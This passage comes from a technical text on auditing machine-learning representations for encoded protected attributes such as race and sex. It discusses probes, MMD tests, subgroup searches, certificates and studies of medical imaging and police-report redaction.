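Removing one feature at a time would make postcode look harmless, because the branch still supplies the same information. Removing either housing or pay frequency destroys all the information the two give about the protected group, so the auditor should also test whether each predicts the group alone. Two features that predict nothing separately but a great deal together form a complex proxy. When the groups differ slightly on 100 features, no pair matters, and the auditor has to remove whole categories of features.

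The auditor needs to retrain the probe after removing a feature, because the old probe's score falls even when another feature could have replaced the missing one. Removing coordinates of Z is less informative, since they have no fixed meaning. Removing an input feature, retraining the encoder and probing the new representation works better.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* simulates removing whole categories of information from police reports. The researchers, who also developed the redaction program bc2, used 1,445 reports from 36 states, each with one arrested person whose race was recorded. A language model scored each report on many possible signs of race, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing and accent. Logistic regressions then used these scores to predict whether the person was non-White, always for a report left out of training. To simulate a redaction rule, the researchers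 dropped the scores for the information it would remove.

| Information available to the probe | AUC within counties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722 to 0.866 |
| What remains after California's required redactions | 0.702 | 0.659 to 0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 | 0.579 to 0.664 |
| County demographics, alleged offences and structure of the report | 0.529 | 0.501 to 0.587 |

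bc2 makes the redactions the state requires and also removes locations and details such as hairstyle and eye colour. These extra removals eliminated 43% of the signal that remained above the baseline. An auditor would conclude that location was probably an important proxy that the state's rule had missed.

The figures assume perfect redaction, because the probe was never given a redacted report. In a separate test on 1,067 reports, 3.3% still contained information that the state requires offices to remove. The probe also couldn't use signs of race that the language model had not scored.

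### Weak probes and small samples

A low score may mean that Z contains little information about S or that the probe is too weak to find it. Logistic regression on the two-coin example would score 0.5, even though the coins determine S. Feldman and colleagues observed that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector, so auditors also benefit from progress in machine learning.

Early tests of fair representations sometimes used a probe weaker than the adversary used to train the encoder. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, gave their probe the same design as the adversary and recovered much more sensitive information than earlier researchers had with logistic regression. On one set of face images, a probe identified race 62.2% of the time from an ordinary gender classifier's representation and 53.3% of the time from one trained to hide race. Guessing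 the most common race would have been right 42.5% of the time. On a set of medical records, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy in identifying patients' age ranges only from 32.5% to 32.0%, compared with 16.0% for guessing.

To strengthen the probe, they then trained another model to predict S directly from the inputs, and a further network to convert the censored representation into that model's features. Using the converted representation raised the probe's accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, recovering most of what censoring had apparently removed.

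*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a limit on how unfair later decisions can be, but like Edwards and Storkey's limit, it holds only if the adversary is the best possible. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) trained neural-network probes on representations from the 2018 method. The probes identified S with 100% accuracy, even when the representations had been trained with a strong penalty.

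A probe can also recover information that a more complex adversary failed to recover. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding their sex, the tissue sampled and the dataset they came from. The adversary was a neural network with several layers, updated five times for every two adversarial updates to the encoder. Its predictions grew worse during training, as intended. Yet a simple logistic regression, trained afterwards on the frozen representation, still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Stronger penalties usually, but not always, lowered the regression's balanced accuracy.

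The mouse study is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't accept the training adversary's failure as proof that a representation no longer contains an attribute. The encoder is trained against one particular adversary at one stage of training, whereas a new probe is trained from scratch on a representation that no longer changes. However, the study didn't audit unequal treatment, and sex was the only protected characteristic among the hidden attributes.

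Flexible probes need more data. In the example of 100 small differences, the best rule is right 84% of the time. A probe that correctly assumes the features are independent, and has to estimate only the group averages, would typically reach 76% when trained on 50 people from each group and 70% when trained on 20. A probe that also had to learn how the features interact would do worse. In the police-report study, gradient-boosted trees trained on a numerical summary of the full text reached an AUC of only 0.673, compared with 0.821 for logistic regression on the language model's scores. The researchers blamed the small sample.

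The test set has to be large too. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a balanced accuracy of 0.52 from 0.50, an auditor needs about 1,900 people from each of two groups in the test set. A report that "the probe performed at chance" should therefore include the confidence interval, the sizes of the training and test sets, and the kinds of model tried.

### Choosing which vector to probe

A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so an auditor has many representations to choose from. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, show how much the choice matters. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to summarise hospital stays, then trained probes to predict which of five racial categories was recorded in the patient's health record. They trained the probes on 20,000 examples and tested them on 2,500, with equal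 numbers from each category, so chance performance was 0.20.

The researchers attached an adversary to the vector for the last token of the prompt. In the version they selected, a linear probe on this vector had an accuracy of 0.203, with an interval of 0.188 to 0.219. But when they averaged the vectors of all the prompt's tokens, linear probes had an accuracy of about 0.32, which is an average gap of 0.15 by the formula for several groups. Organisations often store such averaged vectors for searching documents, so the near-perfect result for the last token would do little to reassure them.

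Even that result was fragile. It came from the version saved at step 1,200 of training, which the researchers had picked by probing saved versions on separate validation data. By step 2,000, the linear probe's accuracy had risen to 0.227, almost the same as the 0.230 for a model trained without adversarial pressure. Neural-network probes were sometimes no stronger than linear ones, and their accuracy on the averaged vectors fell as low as 0.270.

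An auditor should therefore probe the exact vector the organisation stores or passes to its prediction head, taken from the version it uses. The finished summaries need a separate test. A classifier given these summaries identified the racial category 29.9% of the time, about as often as for summaries written by clinicians.

### Tests that compare whole distributions

An auditor can use a two-sample test to check whether two groups' joint distributions differ at all. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar people are within and between groups. The auditor calculates the MMD for the real groups, recalculates it after each of several hundred random shuffles of the group labels S, and counts how often the shuffled labels give a value at least as large as the real one.

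Checking whether a probe beats chance is also a two-sample test, but it is usually less sensitive than MMD because it uses only whether each guess was right, while MMD also uses how much the representations differ. Deka and Sutherland tested their own fair representations both ways. The probes did no better than guessing the larger group, but an MMD test with a trained kernel was far more sensitive, despite using only 64 samples at a time. Part of this difference may be because they scored the probes by plain accuracy, which can hide a real difference between groups when one is much larger.

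With a standard kernel, the auditor may need an unrealistic number of records to detect a complicated difference between the groups. Deka and Sutherland instead train a neural network on half the data to find a kernel that separates them, then run the test on the other half.

As with single features, a significant MMD test result doesn't show how much the difference matters. The probe's score can be converted directly into a gap between groups, so it makes sense to use the MMD test to look for any remaining difference and the probe to estimate the harm it could do.

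Random projection is an alternative that takes less computation. The auditor draws random weights, adds up the weighted features and uses a single-feature check to compare the totals between groups. After many draws, the auditor shuffles S to estimate how large the biggest difference would be by chance. This works well with two features, because most directions reveal a difference in correlation. In the example of 100 small differences, however, even the best of 1,000 random directions would separate the group averages by only about 0.65 standard deviations, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.63. A linear probe can learn the right direction from the data and approach 0.84.

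### Searching for subgroups

A decision tree trained to predict S extends the proxy test from single features to combinations. It divides people into regions by their feature values and gives the protected group's share in each. Unlike a neural network, it produces rules that an auditor can read, such as "attended this school and left before it admitted girls".

Searches can also look for combinations of protected attributes that a model treats differently, a problem Kearns and others called "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes their proof that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem that no known method solves efficiently in every case. Ordinary machine-learning methods usually work in practice, but, as with a probe, finding nothing doesn't guarantee that no subgroup is treated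 differently.

The search also needs a list of attributes that can be used to define subgroups. Chouldechova and Roth ask whether the list should include attributes that are innocuous on their own, such as clothing style, but may matter in combination with race or gender. A longer list protects more people but makes the statistical problem worse.

Correcting for many comparisons requires larger samples. Suppose about half of each group has some feature value, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference. A single comparison requires about 1,600 people in each group. If the auditor tests all 89 groups from the earlier example of race, sex and age, a Bonferroni correction raises this to about 3,700.

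Real subgroups are often far smaller. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, examined 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In its simulations, even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference in error rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes that a looser significance level protects small groups better but makes the model somewhat less useful, because developers then react to more differences that are only noise.

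### When a certificate is possible

A certificate is an upper limit on the gap of any possible decision based on Z. Probes can't provide one, because a better probe may always exist.

If Z takes only a few values, the auditor can estimate TV by counting how many people in each group have each value. With m possible values and n people in each of two groups, the expected error is at most √(m/n). With 10,000 people per group, this bound is about 0.045 for 20 values and 0.32 for 1,000 values, which is too large to be useful. The certificate in *FARE* relies on a representation with few values. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) calls this restrictive and uses mutual information instead, but acknowledges that the resulting limit can be loose.

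For most continuous representations, no sample is large enough to rule out a high TV without further assumptions. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, consider an encoder that gives every distinct input its own vector. The vectors could then determine S completely, but so irregularly that knowing S for the people in the sample wouldn't help predict it for anyone else. TV would be 1, yet every probe would perform at chance. Such cases are unlikely in practice, but the auditor can't rule them out from the data alone.

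Their remedy is to add random noise to each coordinate before releasing Z. Noise blurs together people with similar vectors, so a sample becomes informative about everyone else. If r is the length of the longest vector divided by the standard deviation of the noise, a suitable auditing method will on average underestimate the largest possible gap by no more than

2e^(r²/2) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 people in each, the limit is 0.07 for r = 1 and 0.30 for r = 2. At r = 3 it exceeds 1 and is meaningless. The number of coordinates doesn't matter, but a strong guarantee requires noise on a similar scale to the signal. Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence that the noise made predictions less accurate than those of other fair encoders. The certificate covers only the noisy version, so the organisation must not release or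 use the original.

### Does encoding S predict unfair performance?

Medical images provide the best evidence on this question. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports without disease labels. They chose 480 X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race, and trained a linear probe on the model's frozen features to predict these characteristics. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, tried to identify the same characteristics from the images.

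| Group | Probe's AUC | Gap this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Aged 18 to 40 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Black patients | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Black women | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The radiologists identified sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only marginally better than chance. Their comparison with the probe was uneven because the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. On a separate set of 666 X-rays, CheXzero matched or exceeded radiologists' overall accuracy in detecting three conditions, but its miss rate varied more between groups than theirs did. The researchers suggest that the encoded demographic information could explain this, but finding both in the same model doesn't show that one causes the other.

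Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many networks to detect disease, using different training settings. For each network, they measured how well a new head could predict a demographic attribute from the frozen features, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. Across networks, the correlation between these two measures was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise scans with no sign of disease, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

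Encoding therefore accounted for between about a third and two-thirds of the variation in unfairness among these networks. The link is strong, but the same training settings could have affected both. The researchers also warn that a model may encode an attribute without using it. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives the same warning about its probes, which tested for attributes that were not visible in plots of the main components.

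An experiment that changes the encoding is more informative. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took frozen representations of chest X-rays and erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear model could use. They then trained new prediction heads. The new heads differed less across age groups in how often they labelled sick patients healthy, which suggests that the original heads had relied on some of the erased information. The method leaves in information that only a non-linear model can use, so the study doesn't show what complete removal would do.

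Complete removal could also cause harm. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. This might happen with haemoglobin, for example. Under the usual thresholds, a level of 12.5 grams per decilitre indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman. A model that can't distinguish men from women has to treat this level the same way in both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

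There is also a mathematical limit. If the two groups have different rates of Y, a decision that matches Y perfectly must have a gap of the same size. Any smaller gap has to come from errors, so

error rate in one group + error rate in the other ≥ difference in rates of Y − TV

If 90% of one group and 70% of the other repay their loans, and TV for the representation is 0.05, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.15. A near-chance probe score can therefore indicate that the encoder has discarded information needed for accurate predictions.

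The case for removing demographic information is stronger when a model will be used in a new setting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at the new sites. A hospital adopting an outside model therefore has reason to prefer one with a low probe score, but it still needs to compare error rates between groups of its own patients.
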